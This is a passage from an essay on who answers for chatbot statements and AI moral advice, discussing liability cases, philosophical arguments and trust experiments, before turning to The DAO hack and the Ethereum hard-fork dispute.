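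The conversational score would help the late passenger, because the 90-day refund was on the record of her chat, but it would also help Liang, whose chat recorded the 100,000 yuan wager. A court that wanted to enforce only the refund could borrow the dissenting judge's test from Pintarich's case and ask whether the promise fell within the company's normal practices. Airlines do give refunds, but software companies don't normally bet on their answers. Other offers would be harder to classify. Sixth Tone mentions an AI that offered a Chinese security guard a 100,000 yuan deal for their poetry and proposed a date for the signing.

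### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make the most direct case for the entitlement claim. They rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that a person can be called on to justify. Their argument has four steps:

- Anyone who asserts something takes on responsibility for justifying it to others.
- Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
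- Machines therefore assert nothing, and their output by itself gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything.
- The output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it, which Sparrow and Flenady call vouching.

They think people overlook this because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else uses it. The user thinks she is relying on the machine when she is really relying on a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator.

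This fits Rivers's reasoning well. He found that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable because the customer had no way of knowing that one part of the airline's site was less accurate than another. The chatbot's answer was credible because it was on that site. But Air Canada did not accept responsibility for the answer, at least once the case began. Either it had already vouched for the chatbot by offering it to customers, or Rivers imposed the responsibility against its will. Sparrow and Flenady allow for both, but they warn that it may be unjust to hold people to claims they never vouched for and perhaps could not have checked.

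That warning is weak when Air Canada's chatbot describes the airline's own refund rules, because Air Canada wrote those rules and could have tested the chatbot on them. The warning is more serious for the provider in Hangzhou, whose users might ask about any campus in the country.

One of Brandom's examples shows a limit to the argument. A trained parrot squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Sparrow and Flenady agree that a person who has noticed the pattern can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but they add that the person is responsible for that inference. The only responsible human may then be the user. If she had seen a chatbot answer a hundred questions correctly, she could reasonably believe its next answer, but would have nobody else to blame if it was wrong.

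This is trust with no one answerable to her. The argument therefore supports the entitlement claim when people take somebody's word, but not when they rely on a track record they have seen themselves. Moffatt had apparently seen no such record and was taking the airline's word.

### Answering for a sentence nobody wrote

The ideas of a proxy and of vouching both assume that a person or company can take on responsibility for what a machine produces. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this assumption fails for the more advanced chatbots. He argues that we can only describe their output as stating, promising, requesting and so on. Such acts normally create an obligation to a particular person. If a man tells his friend that the bank opens on Sundays, he is responsible to that friend, not to the public, for the claim being true.

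Löhr argues that the company behind an advanced chatbot can't be responsible for each sentence the chatbot produces, because the system keeps learning after the sale and the company neither controls nor foresees its output. The chatbot can't be responsible either, as we now understand responsibility, so nobody can take on a responsibility that someone should have. Löhr says we could either deny that chatbots speak or broaden the idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second.

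His main example is an imaginary assistant called Alexa 2.0, whose manual warns that it needs about a year to get used to its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technician finds no fault, because the device is still learning, and complaining to the company about the dinner seems futile.

Löhr accepts that proxies work for simple interfaces. If a customer orders chocolate through today's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. Moffatt's question about a refund was much closer to ordering chocolate than to training an oven, so the ruling does not refute Löhr.

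It is also unclear whether a person wrote the chatbot's answer to Moffatt. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chat took place 19 days before ChatGPT was released, so an employee may have typed the answer into a script. Rivers didn't need to know, because he asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate.

A company can be careless about a chatbot without foreseeing a particular sentence, just as a restaurant can be careless about its kitchen without foreseeing which customer will fall ill. Löhr is too quick to conclude that a company has no responsibility for a sentence it didn't control. In the oven example, most of the excuse comes from the warning in the manual, because the buyer had agreed to a year of mistakes. Without that warning, an oven that ignored its owner's instructions would just be a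 bad product.

An operator can therefore pay compensation for a sentence that nobody wrote, correct the system, and accept blame for testing it badly. But it can't give reasons for that sentence the way a person could for his own words, just as the makers of TCAS can't for a particular order to climb. This hardly mattered to Moffatt, who wanted the money. It may matter more to someone whose chatbot companion breaks a promise, because a company's apology for its product is not quite the apology she hoped for. But Löhr's argument requires that she is in fact still owed something, and she may only feel that she is.

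According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou court thought that developers have only limited control over what an AI generates, a premise similar to Löhr's. But it concluded that the chatbot's promise had no legal effect, which is closer to the solution Löhr likes less. Liang had not lost anything by relying on the promise, so the ruling does not seem to have left him uncompensated for anything.

For most users, the burden of proof will probably matter more than whether a chatbot or a person made the statement. Digital Watch reports that a user in China must prove both the developer's fault and concrete harm. Moffatt also had to prove negligence, but Rivers seems to have inferred it from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. Users can rarely find out how a company tested its chatbot, so if they have to prove that the testing was careless, the operator may almost never have to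 pay, even if it is liable in theory.

### When the operator disclaims the answer

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage. It never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not decide whether a suitable clause would have protected the airline, for example a statement in the website's terms of use that the chatbot might be wrong and that Air Canada accepted no responsibility for its answers.

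A disclaimer undermines responsibility most on views that base it on something the operator has done. For Sparrow and Flenady, a disclaimer amounts to a refusal to vouch, so a customer with no other reason to trust the answer would have none. But they also think that a community sets its own standards for vouching, so an airline might be unable to disclaim responsibility in the small print while still presenting the chatbot as the place to ask. On Green and Michel's account, a broad enough disclaimer would withdraw the chatbot's authority to speak for the airline, so even its correct answers would no longer be the airline's statements. For Garcia-Godinez, a disclaimer could narrow the powers of a genuine proxy, but the airline could still be liable for failing to supervise it.

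A disclaimer would matter less on Cousens's view, where the likely test is whether it became part of the conversation. A warning just above the chat box changes what a user can take from the answer, but a clause on a page she never opened probably doesn't. The disclaimer would widen Löhr's gap, since the user would still read the answer as a promise while the company had announced that it owed her nothing.

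The strongest objection to a disclaimer in a case like Moffatt's is that only Air Canada could say what its refund rule was. If customers can't rely on the chatbot's answers, they have to check each one on another page of the same site, which Rivers thought they should not have to do. The provider of a general chatbot has a better excuse. Liang could check the chatbot's claims against the university's official admissions documents, and eventually did. Chinese courts seem to be moving towards a similar compromise, which Gowling WLG describes as strict about illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

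A prominent disclaimer would also fairly test the dependence claim, because it tells people that the operator won't take responsibility for what they are about to read. Most people will never have seen a clause buried in the terms of use, so that wouldn't be a fair test.

Even a prominent notice reaches only people who use the chatbot. The association in Hamburg was the subject of a false statement by Grok that other people could read. It had not relied on Grok for anything, and it could hardly have accepted the risk of such a statement by agreeing to terms of use.

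## Chatbots that give moral advice

Moffatt could hold Air Canada to its chatbot's answer because the airline had a refund rule and could pay. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother can't hold a company to the answer in the same way, because no company decides what she ought to do. A friend would have his own view and would presumably try to live by it, and she could think less of him if he didn't. If people ever want a source with commitments of its own, it should be for moral advice.

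Experiments on chatbots that give moral advice measure whether people rate the advice highly, change their opinions because of it, or do what it says. None of these guarantees the others. Most of the studies measure only ratings or changes of opinion.

### The same words under two labels

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports a December 2022 experiment on whether moral advice influences people differently depending on who they think gave it. The researchers first asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three of each and showed each participant one answer and one version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the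 "bridge" version, he can stop it by pushing a large stranger into its path. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that the same words came from a "moral advisor".

The advice changed people's judgements under both labels. Afterwards, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it, but the judgements they said they would have made also followed the advice.

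Krügel and colleagues conclude that the label made almost no difference. The data support this for the switch dilemma (p = 0.62), but less securely for the bridge, where advice attributed to ChatGPT seems to have had a weaker effect and the difference only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). They also analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, because the others could not correctly say who had advised them, what the advice was, or both. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, and it makes sense to test a label on people who noticed it. But it also removed people who hadn't noticed who was advising them, and they can hardly have been relying on a human to be there.

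In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reports similar results from two studies with 1,925 participants. Advice from ChatGPT and advice from an expert had about the same influence on decisions, although some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were hard to change. People who worried more about making mistakes were easier to influence, whichever adviser they had, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

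### Ratings against a professional ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in a *New York Times* column called The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with advice from the language model GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

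The raters didn't know which advice came from a machine. When they called a passage trustworthy, they were judging the text, and they may well have pictured a human author. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had found a similar preference for machine-written answers among 299 American adults, who also rated moral evaluations without knowing the source. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to writing style. The human answers in Aharoni's study came from undergraduates, so the objection has less force against a comparison with Appiah, a professional writer, although readers could still prefer the machine's style to his.

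Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, separated the text from the label. They took 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column and had GPT-4 answer them, after showing it one of his replies so that it would match his style. They then divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Choices favouring the AI |
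|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Advice from a human expert or from an AI | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

Some of the rise from 27 to 47 per cent may come from a change of question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group said whose advice they would prefer, while the second said which of two answers was more useful. The second and third groups can be compared more directly because both judged the same texts. Telling people which answer came from a machine reduced the share who favoured it by about seven percentage points.

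This penalty is small, given that the alternative was a professional with a reputation to lose. It also includes the effect of anything participants inferred from the labels, such as expertise and life experience, so the part due to answerability is probably smaller still. But participants were choosing the more useful answer for a reader who had written to a newspaper, and did not have to act on the advice themselves.

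In four of the dilemmas, people who had seen both answers chose the AI less often than people who had seen neither. These were some of the less emotional dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers had been more abstract. Some people who ask for moral advice may want an adviser who is willing to commit to an answer.

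### Blame for following the advice

The results are less favourable when participants know that the adviser is an AI and rate the adviser rather than the text. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding people hiding in a cellar. An adviser then gave a verdict and a brief justification. The adviser was a human expert for half the participants and an AI for the rest, with the same verdict and justification.

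Participants trusted the AI less than a human adviser and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. The difference in trust remained after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. Agreeing with a human adviser made people expect to agree with him again, but agreeing with the AI did not have this effect, and people seem to have regarded its good advice as a fluke.

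Participants also said they would blame a person more for following the AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. This may be because a human expert, like a manager who gives an order, can share the blame, which would suggest that people want someone answerable behind moral advice. But participants may just have thought the AI was a worse source. Most people would also blame a man more for following his horoscope than for following his doctor, and the reason has little to do with whether the astrologer can be held responsible.

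An AI's designers might take the expert's share of the blame. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) describes earlier findings that people judge a human more harshly than an AI for the same harmful act, and shift blame from the AI to its designers. These findings fit the belief claim, but they are weak evidence for it because they concern blame after the event.

### Less trusted but equally persuasive

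Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured trust and influence in the same people. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds out it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of the selfish option and four in favour of the altruistic one. Participants read one of these passages, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They then marked on a 100-point line what they thought should be done.

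People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read the altruistic advice, and labelling the advice as a philosopher's or ChatGPT's didn't significantly change this. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

The study was too small to show that the label has no effect. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points either side of the estimated difference between the labels, and that margin is nearly as large as the whole effect of the advice.

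In the second study, 490 people first gave their own answer to a dilemma and then tried out an assistant called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38. AdviceAI then gave everyone one of the prepared passages about the original dilemma, and they answered it again.

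On average, answers changed by 18.5 points, and the useless version was as persuasive as the useful one. A source that recommends dancing as a management technique should lose even purely predictive trust, so this result is odd if people were relying on the adviser at all.

The poor advice was persuasive too. Participants in the first study rated the quality of the selfish passages at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic ones at 79. In the second study, selfish advice was followed by a larger average change (22 points) than altruistic advice (15 points), perhaps because people who start near the generous end of the scale have more room to move toward the selfish end.

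In a third study, AdviceAI gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd reasons may have been less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer to any that seems good enough. Another possibility is that a recommendation without reasons prompts people to think of their own, which is easy when the question is whether to keep a promise to an uncle.

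If people pay so little attention to whether an adviser is competent, they are unlikely to pay much attention to whether anyone is responsible for its advice. These results therefore count against the dependence claim, at least for opinions about a stranger's laptop. Participants gave up nothing by changing their answers and did not have to act on them.

### Robot preachers

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Japan where a robot had begun to give sermons. Visitors who had heard the robot found their preacher less credible and donated less than visitors who had heard a human. The visitors had not been assigned to a preacher at random, so the researchers ran a randomised experiment in a Taoist temple, with similar results.

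The explanation starts from a theory about how religious beliefs spread. Anyone can claim to hold a belief, so listeners look for signs that a preacher believes what he teaches, such as the comforts he gives up for it. A robot makes no such sacrifices and, as far as most listeners can tell, has no beliefs. In a third study, conducted online, people found a sermon less credible when they thought it came from a machine, partly because they doubted that the machine had a mind.

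A temple is responsible for its robot, just as a hospital is responsible for its machines. Worshippers knew where to complain, and the temple presumably approved the sermon. If they had only wanted a responsible institution, the robot should have done about as well as a priest. They seem to have wanted a preacher who was a believer, and such a preacher might have satisfied them even if no one could hold him accountable.

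Soldiers and others who make hard decisions can also doubt a machine's moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decision-making, compared a robot adviser with a human one. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the system was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Participants who followed the robot's advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have been influenced more than they realised, as Krügel and colleagues' participants were.

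The chatbot experiments and the sermons may have had different results because a sermon is harder to judge for oneself. A reader can tell whether four sentences about a laptop make sense. Someone deciding whether to support the way of life described in a sermon can't test its value in an afternoon, so she has to judge it by the preacher. But a robot in a temple is also a novelty, and some visitors may have declined to donate because they found it silly.

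### A manager without motives

Doubts about a machine's mind can also work in its favour. The experiments in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* concern an employee who refuses to help a repeatedly selfish colleague. In theory the refusal is justified because it discourages free riders, but most people won't call it either good or bad. The researchers chose this case because someone with a firm opinion would mostly be checking whether the manager agreed with her.

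In the first experiment, participants saw one manager's verdict on the refusal, and they accepted the verdict equally readily whether the manager was a human or an AI. In the second, participants saw two evaluators who disagreed: a human and an AI, two humans, or two AIs. When the pair was a human and an AI, participants favoured the AI if it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but favoured neither if the verdicts were reversed.

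The researchers suggest that people read motives into a human's approval. A manager who says the refusal was fine may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI that gives the same verdict may seem to be applying a rule impersonally. The researchers didn't measure what motives participants inferred, and they call the explanation tentative. It calls for extra caution because the effect appeared in only one arrangement of the evaluators, after a first experiment had found no effect.

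However, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found support for the same explanation in a different setting. People usually dislike the idea of an AI making moral decisions, but across five studies they evaluated AI more positively than humans at upholding moral rules that somebody else had already made, such as checking a clothing company's suppliers against a ban on child labour. The researchers attribute this preference to a belief that AI has no ulterior motives, such as the desire for a bribe or an easy life that a human inspector might have.

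So removing the human can sometimes raise trust, contrary to the dependence claim. This seems to happen when the rule is already settled and people mainly worry that a person would bend it. Their trust is predictive, because they expect only that the machine will apply the rule evenly. As with Diella, they may also overlook the motives of whoever set up the machine. For example, the company that configures an AI inspector could want it to pass the company's own suppliers.

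### Letting a machine's verdict replace one's own reasons

People's readiness to follow an AI doesn't show that they should. The boldest argument for sometimes deferring to AI extends Raz's account of deference from action to belief. Lange (2025) describes this position, which he calls "AI preemptionism", in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, but he rejects it. On this view, if an AI system is a recognised authority in some field, its output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a conclusion.

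The argument relies on the system's track record. Suppose an AI is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and its user about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The AI will be right and the user wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent of questions, and the user will be right and the AI wrong on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 per cent. If she always follows the AI, she will be right 90 per cent of the time. If she follows her own judgement in a random half of their disagreements, she will lose 13.5 percentage points and gain 3.5, which lowers her accuracy to 80 per cent even though her judgement is better than chance.

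The calculation assumes that the doctor can't tell which disagreements are the AI's mistakes. But she may know that the shadow on an X-ray is a scar from an old operation that wasn't entered into the system. If she is right in most disagreements of that kind, she should overrule the AI in those cases and follow it in the rest.

Lange's first objection to preemptionism is that users may not realise when they are in the doctor's position, because an AI that is nearly always right can seem to have already considered everything they know. His second is that people who get most of their information through AI may be unable to notice when it has misled them. His third is that a user who defers to an opaque system has to abandon her own reasons without getting any in return.

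He proposes instead that an AI's output should count as one weighty reason among others. In the detailed version, the user should normally defer, but should hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

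This looks more like preemptionism with sensible exceptions than like weighing reasons, because a user who finds that none of the four applies defers. Either view requires a reliable adviser but not someone answerable for the advice. Lange does want humans to oversee AI, but his reason is that they can catch its mistakes.

### Keeping score in ethics

Lange's examples come from fields such as medicine and finance, where later events often reveal who was right, but moral advice can't be checked against an agreed set of answers. GPT-4o's high ratings measure its popularity with readers rather than its accuracy. ChatGPT has argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, and if the question has an answer, it was wrong at least once. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), its advice on the two most famous dilemmas has also become more utilitarian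 from one version to the next, whereas a friend whose principles changed that much could at least explain why.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes an early program called MedEthEx. A medical ethicist trains it by judging cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment, and rating how strongly four moral duties bear on each. The program then works out a procedure that explains all her judgements and uses it to predict what she would advise in new cases. One can count how often it succeeds, but the count measures agreement with her, and other ethicists disagree with her. The program can't learn from two trainers who contradict each other. Its user is trusting the ethicist, because the program's advice depends on her moral commitments.

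Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose a disinterested, dispassionate and consistent adviser that would take its commitments from the user's own principles and values. Such an adviser could earn a track record without settling any dispute in ethics, because users could check whether it had drawn the right conclusions from what they already believed. It would need to be reliable, but it would not need its own convictions or a person responsible for it. However, it might also help people with bad principles act on them very efficiently.

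Even a perfect record might not make an AI an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), which predates Lange's paper, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. On their view, the proper candidate for expertise and authority is a hybrid of an AI system and a person who has successfully made it part of her own thinking.

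A preemptionist can answer that he never needed expertise in the sense of understanding, since people rightly defer to thermometers. This answer works better for X-rays than for ethics, because an adviser that understands why promises matter has some chance of noticing when a new case is different, whereas one that merely reproduces past verdicts may not. But understanding doesn't make an adviser answerable. A reclusive scholar who replies to no letters could understand ethics better than anyone. Ferrario and colleagues include a human in the hybrid because of what she can understand, though she might also happen to be someone others can hold responsible.

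### Guidance for someone else's deliberation

All of these arguments treat advice as a verdict to accept or reject. Kim's (2025) dissertation on moral advice, *How to Guide with Words*, starts from what a person does when giving advice. Kim classes advice as a directive, but one that invites the hearer to deliberate. Commands and demands are "speaker-first", in Kim's terms, while advice is "hearer-first" because the speaker offers it for the hearer's sake, and for morality's sake, while respecting the hearer's freedom to choose.

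Suppose a woman is deciding whether to report a senior colleague's misogyny at the risk of her career. A friend advises her to report him, but after thinking about it she decides not to. Unlike an order, which fails if it isn't followed, the advice may still have served its purpose.

According to Kim, a remark counts as advice because the speaker intends to guide the hearer's deliberation. To advise properly, the speaker must also meet other conditions, including having the standing to advise. The hearer can sometimes confer that standing, so it doesn't always require expertise.

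A user who asks a chatbot about her brother could perhaps give it standing in this way, but she can't give it an intention. If chatbots have no intentions, their answers are not moral advice in Kim's sense, however wise they sound. The company behind the chatbot has intentions, but probably none about this woman and her brother. Kim's account therefore requires a speaker who means to help. It doesn't obviously require one who can be held to account, since the writer of an unsigned letter can sincerely mean to guide its reader.

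The lack of a speaker may not matter much to a user who only wants help with her thinking. Landes and colleagues point out that if she changes her mind because she has examined the reasons and found them good, she is relying on her own judgement, so it makes no difference whether the source cared about the truth. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes a similar view among scholars who want artificial advisers to encourage reflection instead of acting as arbiters. A chatbot used this way needs to be thought-provoking, and it doesn't have to be answerable or especially reliable. But in Landes and colleagues' third study, a recommendation without reasons persuaded people as well as one with good reasons, which suggests that people often don't use chatbots this way.

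Many philosophers would object to deferring to a chatbot's moral advice even if the adviser were human. Landes and colleagues observe that it seems odd to believe eating meat is wrong solely because one's priest or ethics professor says so. Critics say such deference stunts moral growth or is inauthentic. These objections concern the person who defers, so putting a responsible human behind the chatbot would not answer them.

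Sparrow and Flenady argue that somebody must vouch for a machine's output. Theirs is the only argument about justification that directly requires an answerable person. This requirement matters less when a user has weighed the chatbot's reasons, because she can then vouch for the conclusion herself. She will have to answer for it in any case. If she sells a laptop she had promised to her uncle, he will ask her to explain, and Myers and Everett's results suggest that he will think worse of her if she says an AI advised it.

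## The DAO, a fund governed by code alone

Some programmers have tried to make rules with no person behind them to question, because a person who can explain a rule can usually make exceptions to it too. Their most ambitious attempt was The DAO, an investment fund that raised about $160 million in 2016 and lost a third of it within weeks.

### A clock nobody can tamper with

The computer scientist Nick Szabo made the case for such rules in "Things as authorities", a 2006 post on his blog Unenumerated. He argues that people already treat clocks, cash registers and locked doors as authorities. Complaints about such devices go back at least to a Roman comedy in which a character curses the sundial for telling him when to eat. Szabo thinks the critics are worried about the wrong thing, because people act strategically toward strangers, and strangers therefore often need impartial devices to deal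 with one another.

His ideal is an authority that nobody can manipulate. A reply under the post, apparently his own, gives the example of a pulsar, a collapsed star that sends out radio pulses at very regular intervals. Anyone with a suitable receiver can use it as a clock, and nobody on Earth can interfere with it. Most people can't afford a receiver and have to ask others for the time, but they will still get the right answer if more than half of those they ask are honest. The reply also mentions stories of employers who owned the only clock in the factory and added a few minutes to every hour, until some of the workers began to carry watches.

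On this view, people have more reason to trust a source when no human stands behind it, which is the reverse of the dependence claim. The argument is convincing for telling the time, which doesn't involve giving orders. A pulsar can show a worker that the factory clock is slow, but her employer decides when her shift starts. Szabo wanted more than reliable clocks, and hoped that computer networks would one day run contracts and property registers that nobody could tamper with.

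### Contracts that carry themselves out

A smart contract is a program that holds money or other assets and releases them when someone meets the conditions in its code. The Ethereum Foundation (2014), which supports the Ethereum computer network, explained the idea with Szabo's example of a vending machine. If a customer puts in at least $1.75 and presses the Coca-Cola button, the machine releases a can and returns any change without a shopkeeper having to agree to the sale.

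On Ethereum, a smart contract runs on many independently owned computers, which all keep the same public ledger (a blockchain) and check one another's results. A vending machine's owner has a key to it, but once a smart contract is on the ledger, even its author can't change it unless the code allows it. People pay on the network in its own currency, ether.

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was a venture capital fund governed by code, with no directors. Investors sent it ether in exchange for tokens, which let them vote on which projects to fund. The code would then pay the winners. According to DuPont (2017), the design took only about 900 lines of code, and the company behind it, Slock.it, hoped others would copy it. When the 28-day token sale ended on 28 May 2016, The DAO held about 11.7 million ether, and DAO Wiki called it the largest crowdfunded project in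 the world.

Under the terms of the sale, if a description of The DAO conflicted with what its code did, the code prevailed. Hinkes (2021), a law article, calls this approach "code deference". An investor who read the terms knew that nothing she had been told about the fund would override the code.

### Paying out before updating the balance

On 17 June 2016, somebody began to withdraw far more than their share of The DAO's ether. Members could leave The DAO by moving their ether into a new fund with the same code. The DAO's program checked the member's balance, paid out, and only then set the balance to zero. But the recipient could be another program, and the payment could trigger it before The DAO's program had set the balance to zero.

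Suppose a member has 10 ether in a fund of 1,000. Her program requests a withdrawal, and the fund's code reads her balance as 10 and sends her 10 ether. As soon as the ether arrives, her program requests another withdrawal. The fund's code hasn't yet reached the line that sets her balance to zero, so it still reads 10 and sends another 10. After 30 withdrawals she has 300 ether. If the fund had updated her balance before paying her, the second request would have failed.

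*If Rockefeller Were a Coder* (Reyes, 2019) reports that the attacker used this method to take ether worth about $55 million. The code kept him from moving it any further for several weeks. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported that volunteers then used the same flaw to drain the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, into their own fund for safekeeping.

The code had let the thief and the rescuers do the same thing. People could call one a theft and the other a rescue only by considering what The DAO was for, but under its terms only the code counted. Philip Nickel's defence of trust in devices relies on what a device is supposed to do. The DAO's terms left no difference between what the code was supposed to do and what it did, so an investor who took them literally had no grounds to be angry about the loss.

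### A vote to change the ledger

Nobody could correct The DAO's program, so Ethereum's developers proposed changing the software that maintained the ledger. Under their first plan, known as a soft fork, miners, the operators paid to add transactions to the ledger, would refuse any transaction that moved the attacker's ether. The developers dropped this plan after researchers showed that someone could exploit it to make miners do unpaid work.

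The remaining option was a hard fork. At a fixed point in the ledger, a new version of the software would move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots to a smart contract that refunded one ether for every 100 tokens. The attacker's withdrawals would stay in the record, but he would lose the money. Each operator could choose whether to run the new version, and if they disagreed, the ledger would split in two.

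In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make the decision. An online poll, Carbonvote, would determine the default setting in Geth, one of the programs for running Ethereum. Holders had one vote for each ether they owned. OpenSea reports 3.96 million votes for the fork and 0.57 million against, or 87 per cent in favour.

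The DAO held 11.7 million ether, about 15 per cent of the total supply. There were therefore nearly 80 million possible votes, and holders cast fewer than 6 per cent of them. Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin* reports that Buterin, who invented Ethereum, later cited the poll as an example of very low turnout. An opinion article in Bitcoin Magazine complained that voters had less than 24 hours to vote and that hardly anyone had publicised the poll beyond a blog post, Twitter and Reddit.

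According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), the fork took place on 20 July with about 85 per cent of miners on the new version. This figure may overstate support for the fork, because miners who accepted the default didn't have to make a choice. CoinDesk reported that investors withdrew about 43 per cent of the money within six hours. But some miners kept the old version going, and exchanges soon began to trade its currency as Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) pointed out in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both ledgers.

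### The community's wishes against a permanent record

Ethereum's leaders mostly defended how the decision was made, and said less about whether the refund was right. Buterin told IBTimes UK that the decision was democratic and not an order from the Foundation. Afterwards he wrote that the Foundation would support the "community consensus", which he inferred from the poll and from which version other services had adopted.

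Supporters also made two practical arguments, which OpenSea summarises. The first was that regulators might step in if the community did nothing. The second was that leaving 15 per cent of the ether supply with a thief would be dangerous, because Ethereum planned to let people who pledged large amounts of ether confirm transactions. The second argument exaggerated the risk, since the attacker had only about 30 per cent of The DAO's ether, less than 5 per cent of the supply.

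Opponents of the rescue published a "declaration of independence" in August (Ethereum Classic, 2016). The signatories conceded that rescuing the investors had "felt right" at first. But they noted that the Foundation had promised applications that "run exactly as programmed", and argued that no transaction was safe if a majority could take back one person's ether. They asked who, in a global community with different laws and beliefs, "is to say what is right and wrong". They also accused the Foundation of calling the poll unofficial until the day before relying on it.

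Opponents of the fork had reason to suspect its supporters' motives. Fortune (2016) reported the complaint that influential supporters had invested in The DAO and stood to benefit from the fork. Todd's *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* quotes a Twitter message from the day of the attack in which Slock.it asked for the identity of anyone organising opposition to a fork. The minority hasn't softened its position since. Ethereum Classic (2025) maintains that immutability is meaningless unless it is unconditional.

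Their slogan was "code is law", which Arvicco (2016) explained in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* as meaning only that transactions on the ledger are final. It had nothing to do with contractual or criminal law. On this reading, a court could still punish the attacker and order him to repay the money, but that would do little to reassure an investor while the attacker remained anonymous.

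Even the old ledger needed people to decide what its rules were. Myers observes in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that once there were two versions, "human choice determines which code is law". The declaration allowed fixes and upgrades to the underlying software, so somebody has to judge whether a proposed change is a repair or an interference.

### Who decides on an exception

In *Now the Code Runs Itself*, Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018) relate the dispute to one between Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt, a German jurist. They explicitly reject Schmitt's Nazism and don't endorse his theory. They draw on Kelsen's idea that a norm is valid if a higher norm authorises it, up to a "basic norm" that people presuppose. Similarly, a blockchain transaction is valid if it follows the protocol, regardless of who made it or why. Kelsen's account of validity is separate from his principle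 that every command needs a commander.

Schmitt objected that legal rules apply only in normal conditions, and that somebody has to decide when conditions are normal. He called that person the sovereign. Reijers and colleagues ask how far the attack on The DAO was an exception to normal conditions.

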